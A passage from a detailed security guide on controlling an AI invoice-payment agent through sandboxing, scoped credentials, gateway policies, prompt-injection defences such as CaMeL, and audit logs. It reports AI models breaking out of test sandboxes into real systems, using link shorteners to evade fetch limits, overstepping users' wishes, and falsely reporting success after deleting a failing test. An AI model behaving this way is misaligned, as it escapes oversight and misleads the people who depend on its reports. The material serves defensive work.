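The allowlist can't always be as short as the client would like. The invoice agent's code needs no network access to read a scanned file. But if the payment tool is an MCP server, Anthropic's service will not start a limited session until the client allows that server's host, which also lets code in the sandbox contact it. The remaining protection is that this code has no key. On OpenAI's service, an MCP server that runs as a program inside the hosted sandbox currently requires open network access, so the client must give up its allowlist to use one.

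### Keeping the keys out of the sandbox

Anthropic's service keeps the session log, the harness and the sandbox separate. The harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a command and receiving text back. If a sandbox fails, the harness can start another, and if the harness fails, a new one reads the log and continues. Anthropic separated them partly for reliability, but the separation also improves security. According to Pluto, a compromised sandbox cannot alter the log or reach the vault.

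The earlier design kept credentials in the same sandbox as the code, so someone who stole Anthropic's access tokens could have used them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower powers but decided not to rely on this, because it would have had to assume that Claude could find no harmful use for a limited token, even as models become more capable. It removed the tokens from the sandbox instead, which doesn't require that assumption.

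Keeping keys out of the agent's sandbox is better evidence than a promise that the agent won't misuse them. The promise covers every future situation, including attempts to deceive the model, and no one can test them all. Anthropic's setup guide states that "Model behavior is not a security control." Someone can check whether a key is in a particular sandbox, and if it isn't, a hijacked model can't read it out.

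OpenAI offers a version that a client can test directly. Code in the sandbox receives a placeholder instead of the real key, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the key when a request goes to an approved host. A client can print the value from inside the sandbox to confirm that it is the placeholder, but this checks only one location. A more thorough test would be to store a made-up key with a distinctive value and search every file and setting in the sandbox for it.

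The vault also protects only the keys that the client puts in it. Pluto confirmed that the agent can read anything in its instructions, attached files or the sandbox's ordinary settings, so a developer who pastes a payment key into the prompt bypasses the vault. Some payment systems also require the caller to sign each request with the key, which is impossible with OpenAI's placeholder. For these systems, OpenAI advises keeping the key in the client's own application and letting the agent request the operation from that application.

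A client should also know how to withdraw a key in an emergency. Deleting a key from OpenAI's vault does not cancel it with the bank that issued it or stop a session that is already running, so the client has to do both itself.

### When the client runs the sandbox

A client that runs the sandbox on its own machines can check most of these limits itself instead of relying on the provider. OpenAI lists only two hosts that its program in the client's sandbox must reach, so the client can block all others and see whether the agent still works. Anthropic's equivalent program needs only outgoing encrypted web traffic.

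Some of this benefit disappears if the client rents the sandbox. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel as companies that can supply one. The client then chooses the settings but depends on another company for the isolation.

Running the sandbox also gives the client new ways to make mistakes. The program that connects to OpenAI holds a key that the agent's code can read. That key can only connect sandboxes to the service, so the client limits the possible damage if it follows OpenAI's advice and keeps its main application key elsewhere.

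A setting may also protect less than its name suggests. Suppose the client keeps its approved vendor list in one of Anthropic's memory stores, a set of notes that the agent can consult, and marks it read-only. Anthropic explains that in a client-run sandbox this protects the stored original, but the agent's commands can still change the local copy. The agent might then read an altered vendor list for the rest of that session. Anthropic advises clients who can't accept this to disable the agent's command tool and any custom tool that writes files. The client would do better to keep the list in the payment system, which checks it independently of the agent.

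The provider remains responsible for much, including the security of the session, the work queue and the separation between clients. Calls to remote MCP servers still bypass the client's sandbox, but OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that an MCP server on OpenAI's service can instead connect from the client's environment. A client that wants the payment call to pass through its own firewall should choose that option.

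An automated test can give a sandbox a perfect score without examining it. LatticeFlow AI's *Execution Sandbox (Claude Managed Agent)* scores whether administrator rights and file access stay inside the sandbox. If the sandbox runs in Anthropic's cloud, the test reads the environment's type from the settings and returns a perfect score, relying on Anthropic's guarantee. If the client runs the sandbox, the test returns an error without examining it, because only a penetration test could verify the isolation. LatticeFlow documents this behaviour, but a client that saw only the two results might conclude that the sandbox it can inspect is the less secure one.

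### Test environments connected by mistake

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that several sandboxes it had believed to be sealed were open to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes tests in which Claude models were supposed to break into fictional computer systems but broke into those of three real organizations. Anthropic's instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments, built by an outside partner called Irregular, connected. Neither company knew, and neither did the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by publication.

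Anthropic discovered the incidents by searching 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The search missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. In September, Anthropic reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In its September assessment, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to discount evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

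These incidents are poor evidence of how often an invoice agent would misbehave, because the models' task was to attack something and they ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released models. They are much better evidence about premise 4, that the running system is the one the assessor examined. A reviewer who had read the description of the test environments would have found nothing wrong with it, but it did not match the machines that were running, and in one case nobody noticed for about seven months.

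Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also found misconfigurations in its own internal test sandboxes. Models had used some of them, but this did not compromise any outside system.

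Anthropic also changed how it advises partners to write instructions. A prompt should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", since the second may be false. A false statement may have led Claude to question whether the systems it encountered were real. A client that tells its invoice agent "this is only a test account" takes a similar risk.

OpenAI's incident had a different cause. The sandbox was correctly configured to be sealed, but the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Checking the settings beforehand would have found nothing wrong. Premise 2 failed because the boundary did not enforce its policy. A client therefore needs evidence that the settings are right and separate evidence that the sandbox can withstand an attack.

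### Evidence a client can request

The easiest evidence to request is an export of the configuration. For the invoice agent, it should show the network mode, every allowed host, any switches that add more hosts, the limits on web tools and the files each session receives. Anthropic does not keep old versions of an environment's settings, so an export shows only the current state, and the client should save a dated copy whenever something changes. On OpenAI's service, a client can put the network policy in a template. Sessions can tighten that policy but not loosen it, so checking one template covers every session that uses it.

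The client can check whether the running system enforces the exported settings by trying to reach a host that is not on the list from inside the sandbox. Anthropic's service refuses an ordinary web request to such a host with an error that names the host. The client should also try an allowed host in the same test, because if both requests fail, the network may be down. The web tools need a separate test because they use a different path.

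Ideally this test would run before every session. On OpenAI's service a client may be able to automate it, because the agent does not start if a setup command fails. The client would first have to confirm that the agent's network rules also apply during setup. In Codex cloud, setup scripts have full internet access even when the agent will have none, so a test at that stage would raise a false alarm.

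To learn whether a skilled attacker could break out, which a connection test cannot show, a client can ask for a penetration test, in which specialists try to defeat the controls. The test's scope matters more than its overall verdict. A test of the provider's website is irrelevant to the sandbox, and even a sandbox test is weak evidence if the testers never ran code inside it. The client should ask whether the testers attacked the sandbox from within, whether they tried to reach the vault and other clients' data, which version they tested, and what the provider has fixed since.

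The client should also ask whether the testers used current AI models, since OpenAI's models found an escape route that people had missed. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own sandbox, under close supervision, before an evaluation starts.

Remote attestation shows only whether the provider's machine is running the software that an assessor reviewed. When the machine starts, a processor with built-in security features computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. The client sends a random number, and the processor returns that number and the fingerprint in a signed statement. The number shows that the statement was created after the client's request. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so the client can check that a genuine chip produced the statement.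 The client then compares the fingerprint with that of the reviewed software.

Attestation is about the most direct evidence available for premise 4, but it identifies the software without showing that the software is safe. The fingerprint is useful to a client only if someone independent has examined the program that produces it. The processor usually takes the fingerprint at startup, so it may miss settings that load later, such as an allowlist. The fingerprint also covers only the machine that produced it, so a sandbox could pass attestation while the harness, the vault and the network proxy run unexamined on other machines. If the mistake in Anthropic's test environments lay in the surrounding network, the sandbox would probably have passed attestation every time.

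Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud do not mention remote attestation in the setup guides for their hosted sandboxes, so a client that wants it will have to ask for it. For an agent that pays invoices of up to $5,000, the connection test is probably a better use of the client's time.

### Harm that never touches the sandbox

Even if the client has all of this evidence and every item is sound, the agent can still pay a fraudulent invoice. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice for $3,200 in the name of a listed vendor, a manager approves it by mistake and the agent pays it. If the payment tool is a remote MCP server, the call never enters the sandbox. If it is a custom tool, the call runs in the client's own application, where, as Pluto notes, the sandbox's protections do not apply. The agent has used a permitted tool with a key it never saw, and every test of the sandbox would give the same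 result after the payment as before it.

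## Permission scoping: limiting what the agent may do with its tools

Permissions have to limit what the agent does with its tools, and the first step is to decide whose permissions it uses.

### Whose authority the agent uses

When the agent calls the payment system, its credential may identify the person who asked for the work, an account that several people or programs share, or the agent itself.

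An agent that uses a finance manager's account can do whatever the manager can, which may include approving invoices as well as paying them. Many businesses give those two powers to different people so that nobody can both approve a fake invoice and pay it. An agent that runs on a nightly schedule also has no user present to sign in.

A shared connection can also let people use permissions they don't have themselves. Levi describes two settings for ChatGPT workspace agents. Either each person who runs the agent signs in with their own account, or everyone uses a single shared connection. An agent in Slack must use a shared connection for each app. Suppose the finance manager sets up the payment system's connection with a personal login and puts the invoice agent in a Slack channel. A salesperson in the channel, who has no right to pay anyone, asks it to pay a $4,800 invoice. The payment system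 receives the manager's credential and applies the manager's limits. The payment record will probably name the manager too.

OpenAI recommends a service account (an account created for software) and gives administrators a separate switch that stops staff from publishing agents with their personal connections. Anthropic's vaults have a similar weakness, because anyone with an API key for a workspace can start a session that uses that workspace's credentials. A client could give the invoice agent its own workspace.

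Google goes furthest towards giving the agent its own identity. It gives each agent a 24-hour certificate and replaces it automatically. Google ties the agent's Google Cloud access tokens to that certificate, so a stolen token doesn't work from another machine. This protects against token theft but not against a misled agent, which still holds a valid token.

In a second Cloud Security Alliance survey (Baron, 2026), only 36% of organizations gave agents a dedicated identity, while 43% used shared service accounts and 31% let agents act under a person's identity (respondents could choose several answers). Seventy-four percent agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. The survey's sponsor, Aembit, sells identity management for agents, and the summary slightly overstates the data. It states that 68% of organizations "cannot clearly distinguish" an agent's actions from a person's,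 but that figure includes everyone who did not choose "very clearly".

### Credentials for one task

An agent with a permanent payment key can use it at any time for any purpose the key allows, and so can anyone who steals it. OpenAI recommends granting authority separately for each task. When work begins, the system creates a task token that identifies the agent, whoever started the work and the permitted purpose. The harness then exchanges this token for a short-lived credential limited to one resource and one kind of action.

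For the invoice agent, the nightly schedule would create a task token for paying invoices. The harness might exchange it for a credential that can submit payments for 15 minutes and cannot edit vendor records. That would stop the agent from changing a vendor's bank details and then paying the new account. A client can check both limits by trying to edit a vendor record with the credential and by trying to use it after it should have expired.

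A credential's scope usually covers whole operations, such as "submit payments", and rarely restricts the vendor or amount. Even if the credential expires after 15 minutes, the agent has time to make a bad payment. Enforcing limits on vendor and amount requires checking each call.

### A gateway policy for the invoice agent

A gateway can apply such limits to every call. Amazon's version, AgentCore Policy, became available to all AWS customers in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Its rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for specifying who may do what.

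According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway refuses every call unless a Cedar "permit" rule applies to it. If a "forbid" rule also applies, the gateway still refuses the call. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.

A policy for the invoice agent might look like this if the client has three approved vendors and has suspended payments to one of them, V-387, during a dispute.

```
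permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___pay_invoice",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "invoice-agent" &&
  context.input.amount <= 5000 &&
  ["V-104", "V-221", "V-387"].contains(context.input.vendor)
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___pay_invoice",
  resource
)
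when { context.input.vendor == "V-387" };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway. The values after "context.input" come from the tool call. Three requests show how the rules combine.

| Request | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,200 to V-104 | Applies | Does not apply | Allowed |
| $5,001 to V-104 | Does not apply | Does not apply | Refused, because nothing permits it |
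| $900 to V-387 | Applies | Applies | Refused, because forbid overrides permit |

None of these decisions depends on the model. If a line in an invoice leads the agent to try to pay $50,000 to a stranger, the gateway refuses the call, just as it would if the agent had tried to make the payment by mistake. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, when an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway also leaves out any that the policy would always refuse.

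The policy controls only the calls that pass through the gateway. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* describes a problem that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found in the starter toolkit for AgentCore. The toolkit generated access roles so broad that any agent could read and corrupt every other agent's memory. An agent under a strict payment policy could still have wide access elsewhere in the account, so the client should ask to see the agent's cloud role as well as the gateway's rules.

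The client should also ask whether the gateway enforces the rules. AWS offers a log-only mode for testing, which records the gateway's decision but lets the call through regardless. The policy text is the same in both modes, so the client can't tell from it whether the rules are enforced. Sending the gateway a $5,001 payment from a test account will show whether it blocks the call.

### Which inputs the agent can alter

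The policy above relies on the agent's username, the amount and the vendor. The username comes from a signed token, and the model can't change it. The amount and vendor come from the model's tool call, so they may seem less trustworthy.

This hardly matters for the amount, because the gateway checks the same call that it passes on. If the agent enters $500 for a $50,000 bill, the vendor receives $500. The limit must be in the same units as the tool, though. If someone sets it at 500,000 thinking the tool counts in cents, but the tool counts in dollars, the agent can pay up to $500,000 at a time.

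Checking the vendor number controls where the money goes only if the payment tool uses that number to look up the bank account in the client's records. If the tool also accepts an account number, the agent can enter V-104 with a stranger's account, and the policy will allow the payment. The client can prevent this by removing the account number from the tool's inputs.

An approval field is different because it has no effect of its own and shows only the agent's claim that a payment was approved. The policy above doesn't mention approval, so it would allow a $3,200 payment that no manager had seen.

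AWS addressed this in the summer of 2026 with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to the recorded results of earlier tool calls. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a refund above $500, which the gateway refuses unless an approval tool has returned "approved" for the same charge within the past 30 minutes. The agent can request that approval but can't write the approval tool's result itself.

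An equivalent rule for the invoice agent would allow a payment only after a lookup in the accounting system has returned an approved invoice. The payment should match that invoice's vendor and amount as well as its number. Otherwise the agent could look up an approved invoice for $300 and pay $5,000 under its number.

### What automated analysis proves

A test covers only the requests that someone thought to send. Cedar's analysis tool instead converts the policies into mathematical formulas and uses them to analyze every possible request. This is possible because Cedar has no loops and keeps no state between requests.

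The analysis can detect a rule that permits everything. AWS's example allows a discount if the order quantity is at least 100 or less than 100, which is always true. A careless edit could disable the $5,000 limit in the same way. The analysis can also detect a rule that never applies, such as one that requires a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier when each customer has only one. Such a rule is harmless if it was meant to permit something, but one meant to forbid something provides no protection.

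Comparing two versions of a policy is probably the most useful check for a client. If someone changes the forbid rule to apply only when the vendor is V-387 and the amount is above $1,000, the $900 payment from the table would go through, even though the rule is longer and looks stricter. In a similar example from AWS, the tool labels the new version "More permissive". The comparison tool is open source, so a client that receives the policy files can run it without relying on the provider. The client could also write a reference policy that allows any payment up to $5,000 to a listed vendor, and check after each change that the real policy allows nothing more.

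The provider may be able to save a policy despite such findings. AWS's *Policy create and update* explains that a validation setting determines whether a finding blocks the change, so a client should ask which setting the provider uses.

All of these results are about the policy. The formulas don't include the client's mandate, so the analysis would not flag a policy that lets the agent renew a subscription nobody asked it to renew. It would also not detect a small flaw in the policy above, which allows negative amounts because they count as "at most 5,000". Whether a payment of minus $400 does any harm depends on the payment system.

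AWS also offers a tool that translates written rules into policies, but these may not fully capture the mandate. AWS warns that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant", and leaves that judgement to the person responsible for the document. The tool returns the policies with a list of the rules it could not translate, such as a rule that agents should act in the customer's best financial interest, which contains no condition that a gateway could check.

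That second list is worth requesting because, if a client runs its own accounts-payable manual through the tool, the list shows part of the mandate that this gateway can't enforce.

### One purchase in three payments

Suppose a vendor sells the client equipment for $12,000, and the agent pays for it in three payments of $4,000. This could happen without any dishonesty. The vendor might send three invoices, or the agent might try the full amount, be refused and look for another way to finish the task. The gateway allows all three payments because each is below $5,000 and goes to a listed vendor. Cedar evaluates every request separately, so it doesn't add the payments together.

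Dogwood can add up earlier payments. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that refuses any transfer that would bring the total within five minutes to $3,000 or more, so the gateway allows two transfers of $1,000 and refuses the third. A similar rule with a $10,000 limit would refuse the third payment for the equipment.

Such a rule is easy to get subtly wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap and an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the gateway lets all $6,000 through because none has completed yet. If the rule adds up requests, the gateway refuses the third. The two versions differ by one word, and a test that sends payments one after another would not reveal the difference.

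The gateway's total also covers only one session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the calling software chooses the session's identifier, a new session starts from zero, and no rule can look back more than 24 hours. AWS warns that a session limit is not a security control against a determined caller, who can start another session. The invoice agent can get around the limit without intending to, because it starts a new session every night. If the three invoices arrive on three different days, the total never rises above $4,000.

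The payment system is a better place to keep the total, because it can count every payment to the vendor over any period, whichever session, agent or employee made it. It should count each payment when it accepts the request, to avoid the problem with simultaneous transfers. Keeping the total there follows OpenAI's advice to put a control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

The client still has to decide which payments to add together. A nightly total catches a burst of payments but misses a purchase spread over a week. A monthly limit of $10,000 per vendor would stop the third $4,000 payment, but only after $8,000 had left the account. It would also block a regular supplier that legitimately bills $4,000 three times a month. A total for each purchase order is more precise, because the system can compare the payments with the amount a manager approved for that purchase. This works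 only if every invoice carries a purchase order number that someone has checked.

Keeping the running total in the payment system instead of the gateway also lets the gateway's rules stay simple enough to analyse formally. InfoQ reports that Cedar's formal analysis cannot be used on a set of policies once it includes history-based rules, so a client that puts the total in Dogwood loses some of the evidence described in the previous section. The approval check involves the same trade-off, which a payment system that verifies approvals itself would avoid.

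### Rules that a model judges

The vendor, amount and running total don't show what a payment is for. Some platforms therefore use a second language model to judge each tool call against rules in plain English. Google calls its version Semantic Governance.

Google Cloud's *Overview* describes a policy engine that checks the tool calls an agent's model proposes. Google's gateway intercepts each call and sends it to the engine, along with the user's request, the conversation and the client's rules. The engine's model checks whether the call fits the request and follows the rules. If either check fails, the engine removes the call and returns an explanation that the agent can show the user. For example, summarizing a calendar doesn't require sending email, so the engine would block an email call made during that task even if the agent has permission to send email.

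For the invoice agent, a client might write: "Pay only for goods or services already supplied. Do not renew subscriptions or accept new terms." This instruction is much closer to the mandate than any list of vendors. A Cedar rule can express it only if a trusted system has already labelled each payment as a renewal or an ordinary bill.

The judge is also a model, so it can misread a renewal notice for the same reasons the agent did. It also reads the conversation, which may contain text an attacker wrote. Google Cloud describes the check as an addition to ordinary access rules and gives no error rate for it.

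Anthropic has measured a comparable check, a classifier that reviews its coding agent's actions. According to results from March reported by the blog gu-log (2026), the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, few enough that users would seldom notice. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly range from about 9% to 30%.

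The classifier's first stage alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage removed nearly all of the false alarms but let more overeager actions through. These results come from coding tasks with early 2026 models, so they are weak evidence of the error rates for invoices. But they suggest that a client should ask for both error rates, because a provider can improve either one by making the other worse.

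Google Cloud suggests using Semantic Governance to enforce "strict dollar thresholds", among other things. This seems a poor use for it, since a Cedar rule can compare two numbers without error. OpenAI advises never relying on a model's judgement alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically. A sensible design would first apply fixed rules to the vendor, the amount and the total, then use a model to catch some of the payments that satisfy all three rules but still look wrong.

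A client that reads its own policies should watch for rules that apply an exact test to a model's estimate. An AWS policy, for instance, can refuse a document if a detector's confidence score for the presence of a Social Security number is at least 20%.

### Asking a person

A client can also require a person to approve certain calls, so that the agent has no authority to make them until someone grants it. Levi found that ChatGPT workspace agents need approval for any action that writes to a connected app, unless the person who built the agent turned this off. On Anthropic's service, tools from an MCP server require approval by default, but the built-in tools, which can run commands, do not.

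Anthropic's approval settings don't apply to custom tools, which run in the client's own application. A client that wraps its payment tool as a custom tool so that the call runs on its own machines therefore has to build the approval step itself.

Approval becomes a weaker safeguard as people get used to granting it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who receive many requests "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", and the company built its classifier partly for this reason. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the classifier would replace the prompts by default on most subscription plans, though Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. Yan's study also suggests this weakness, since participants had approved most of the overreach that went ahead under their ask-me-first rules.

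The number of requests is the easiest thing for a client to change. If the invoice agent makes 40 payments a night and asks about all of them, the manager faces 40 prompts in the morning. If it asks only about payments above $2,000 and payments to vendors it has never paid, there might be five.

OpenAI advises that approval requests show the reviewer the proposed effect and destination, not merely the name of a familiar tool. If the request reads "Pay $3,200 to V-104 for invoice 7731, bank account changed yesterday", the manager can see a reason to stop that "Allow Payments?" would leave out. The system should take these details from the tool call and the client's own records, because a summary by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

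An approval should also cover only one payment. AWS gives an example of a rule in which a completed transfer uses up the approval, so a second transfer needs a new one. Without such a rule, a manager who approves one $4,000 payment may unknowingly approve the other two.

### Separating instructions from data

All the controls described so far are meant to limit the harm if an agent is misled. Researchers are also trying to make agents harder to mislead by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions.

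The best-known design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A "privileged" model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program. For the invoice agent, this program might fetch tonight's approved invoices, extract the vendor and amount from each and pay them. A second, "quarantined" model reads the invoices and fills in the values but has no access to tools. Ordinary software then runs the program. A sentence in an invoice such as "forward all records to this address" can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never saw it.

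An invoice that says "our bank details have changed" might still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong account number. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and checks the labels before every tool call. A policy could block any payment whose account number came from an invoice rather than from the client's vendor list.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with little loss of performance on ordinary work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also describes the loss as comparatively modest, and as likely to shrink as models get better at planning.

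Later reruns were less encouraging about how many tasks an agent can complete under CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It completed 49 of them. On the banking tasks, which most resemble the invoice agent's work, it completed 6 of 16, and its policies blocked at least 6 of the other 10. Many of the other failures came from bad plans, which a stronger model would probably reduce. A stronger model would help less with blocked tasks that require data from an untrusted source.

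Turning off CaMeL's policy checks restores the agent's usefulness but removes much of its protection. In the reruns reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with the checks on but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. Another system in the same comparison, RANDORI, achieved nearly perfect security while completing about as many tasks as an undefended agent. If that result holds up outside the benchmark, the trade-off may come more from CaMeL's design than from the general approach.

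CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before the agent runs any of it. It can apply rules about order, such as "no payment before an approval". It can also require that something does happen, for instance that every payment leads to an entry in the ledger. A gateway can't enforce that kind of requirement because it can only refuse calls. In a test about responding to security alerts, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this gap because they wrote the test around rules that CaMeL can't express. CaMeLoT must leave some checks until the program runs, since facts such as who can read a file may not be known beforehand.

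These designs protect the agent's plan better than they protect its data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that attacks using false data still succeeded in 23.1% of cases under CaMeL, compared with 49.1% without a defence.

*The LLMbda Calculus* describes an attack that succeeded against CaMeL and treats it as a limit of data-flow tracking in general. The user asks the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker controls. Because the user asked the agent to follow the document, tracking where the data came from can't distinguish an honest instruction from a false one. CaMeL's developers excluded this case from the attacks they set out to stop.

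An invoice agent routinely acts on information from the documents it processes. The client can reduce this reliance by having the agent take as little as possible from each document. For example, the agent can take only the invoice number from the file, then get the amount that a manager approved from the accounting system and the bank account from the vendor record.

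## Audit logs: showing what the agent did

If the invoice agent pays a wrong bill despite its permissions, the client will want to know what happened and whether anything else went wrong that night. Providers offer audit logs for this purpose and also as evidence that an agent has not overstepped, which is harder to show from a log.

### The entries for one payment

OpenAI recommends that the record link whoever started the work to the agent, the task, the action, its effect, and any approvals or policy decisions. For a $3,200 payment to vendor V-104, the entries might look like this.

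| Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00:00 | Scheduler | Nightly job "pay approved invoices", created by user 118, starts session 2291 |
| 01:00:01 | Harness | Agent "invoice-agent", configuration 14, model name and version; task: pay invoices approved since yesterday |
| 01:00:08 | Harness | Call 1: list approved invoices. Result: invoice 7731, V-104, $3,200, approved by user 131 at 16:42 |
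| 01:00:15 | Harness | Call 2: pay invoice 7731, V-104, $3,200 |
| 01:00:15 | Gateway | Call 2 allowed under policy version 9, enforcement on |
| 01:00:17 | Payment system | Call 2 accepted as payment P-90412, to the account on file for V-104 |
| 01:00:18 | Harness | Result of call 2: accepted, P-90412 |
| Next morning | Bank | $3,200 debited, reference P-90412 |

The call number and the payment reference link entries from different systems. Without them, an investigator has to match entries by time and amount, which fails when two vendors each bill $900 on the same night.

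The gateway's log entry should state whether enforcement was on. Levi notes that Google's gateway has a dry-run mode, much like AWS's log-only mode, so an entry marked "refused" could describe a payment that went through. The gateway should also log the payments it actually blocks. If an agent tries to pay $12,000, is blocked, and then makes three payments of $4,000, the pattern is obvious only if the gateway recorded the first attempt.

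The log should record the final destination of each web request. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models using link-shortening services to get around limits in their tool for fetching web pages. A log that kept only the requested address would presumably show the shortening service but not the page the link led to.

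### The model's account of its reasons

A session log usually also contains the model's explanations of its work, written during the task or in a closing summary. A sentence such as "Paid invoice 7731 after confirming approval" looks much like a log entry, but the model generated it, and nothing ensures that it matches what happened. The payment system's entry is better evidence because that system recorded it on receiving the payment, independently of the model's account.

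Such summaries are sometimes false. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research lab Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In around 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests to a new format, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The rate for invoice work could be quite different, but at 2% an agent that runs every night would produce about seven badly misleading summaries a year.

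The explanations are still worth keeping. In the case of the deleted test, the removal appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its summary. An investigator can use the explanations as leads and check them against the recorded actions. If the agent reports an approval in its summary, for example, the log should contain the lookup that found it.

An explanation can also be sincere and wrong. A misled agent might write that it used a new account because the vendor had changed banks. The investigator would then know which document to look at, but not whether the vendor had really changed banks.

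To understand why the agent acted, a client also needs to know what input the model received at the time, which the session log may not show. Anthropic explains that its harness can trim or reorganize earlier events before passing them to the model, while the session log keeps the originals. Suppose a manager told the agent early in the session to hold invoice 7731, but the harness had dropped that message from the model's prompt by the time the agent paid. The log would still contain the message. A client should ask whether the provider also records what it sent to the model at each step.

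### Whose action it was

An entry that reads "finance-ops paid $3,200 to V-104" doesn't show who made the payment if two employees and an agent all use the finance-ops account. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (March 2026) reported that 68% of organizations can't clearly tell agent activity from human activity, counting everyone who did not answer "very clearly". The survey had only 228 respondents, but the result is unsurprising given how many organizations let agents use shared accounts or a person's identity.

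The client has to give the agent its own identity beforehand, because if two users share an account and every log entry carries the same name, no later analysis can separate them. The log also needs to record the person or schedule that started the work. If a salesperson asks the agent in Slack to pay a bill, an entry that names only "invoice-agent" correctly identifies who paid it but doesn't show who requested the payment.

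### Altered entries and missing entries

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the system wrote them. It is complete if it contains every event it should. Providers can prove integrity with simple mathematics, but completeness is much harder to prove.

The usual tool for integrity is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which take too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule: multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the payment in dollars and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

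| Entry | Original payment | Fingerprint | Altered payment | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,200 | 200 | $3,200 | 200 |
| 2 | $940 | 340 | $490 | 890 |
| 3 | $4,108 | 488 | $4,108 | 338 |

Changing the second payment from $940 to $490 also changes the third fingerprint, although the third payment is the same. If the client saved the number 488 that night, it can tell a year later that a log ending in 338 is not the one it was shown. Without a saved fingerprint the chain proves very little, because a provider that controls the whole log could alter an entry, recompute everything after it and present a log that is perfectly consistent. (The toy rule is easy to fool, since a payment of $1,940 gives the same fingerprint as one of $940. SHA-256 exists to make such matches impractical to find.)

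To check one entry in a long chain, the client may have to recompute thousands of others. A Merkle tree avoids this by joining fingerprints in pairs, then joining the results in pairs, until one fingerprint, called the root, remains. Suppose there is a fourth payment of $1,515, and each payment's own fingerprint is its last three digits. Joining two fingerprints means multiplying the left one by 7, adding the right one and keeping the last three digits.

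```
                 651
               /     \
            340       271
           /   \     /   \
        200    940 108    515
     $3,200  $940  $4,108  $1,515
```

A client that has saved the root, 651, can check that the $4,108 payment is in the log. The provider sends the client two fingerprints, 515 and 340. The client joins 108 with 515 to get 271, then joins 340 with 271 to get 651, which matches the saved root. For a log of a million entries, the provider would need to send only about 20 fingerprints. The client learns nothing about the other payments, which is useful when one log holds several clients' records.

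Suppose the agent also paid $2,750 to a stranger that night, but a bug kept the harness from recording it. The chain still ends in 488 and the root is still 651, because both calculations use only the entries that exist. Numbering the entries would reveal a later deletion, but not a payment that was never recorded.

Events can go unrecorded without any bug or bad intent. In Anthropic's design, the harness writes the session log but receives only text from the sandbox. If a script extracting the amount from a scanned invoice also contacts an outside website because of a flaw in the file, the session log might contain only the command and the amount. The request to the website would have gone through the network proxy, so the client needs the proxy's log too.

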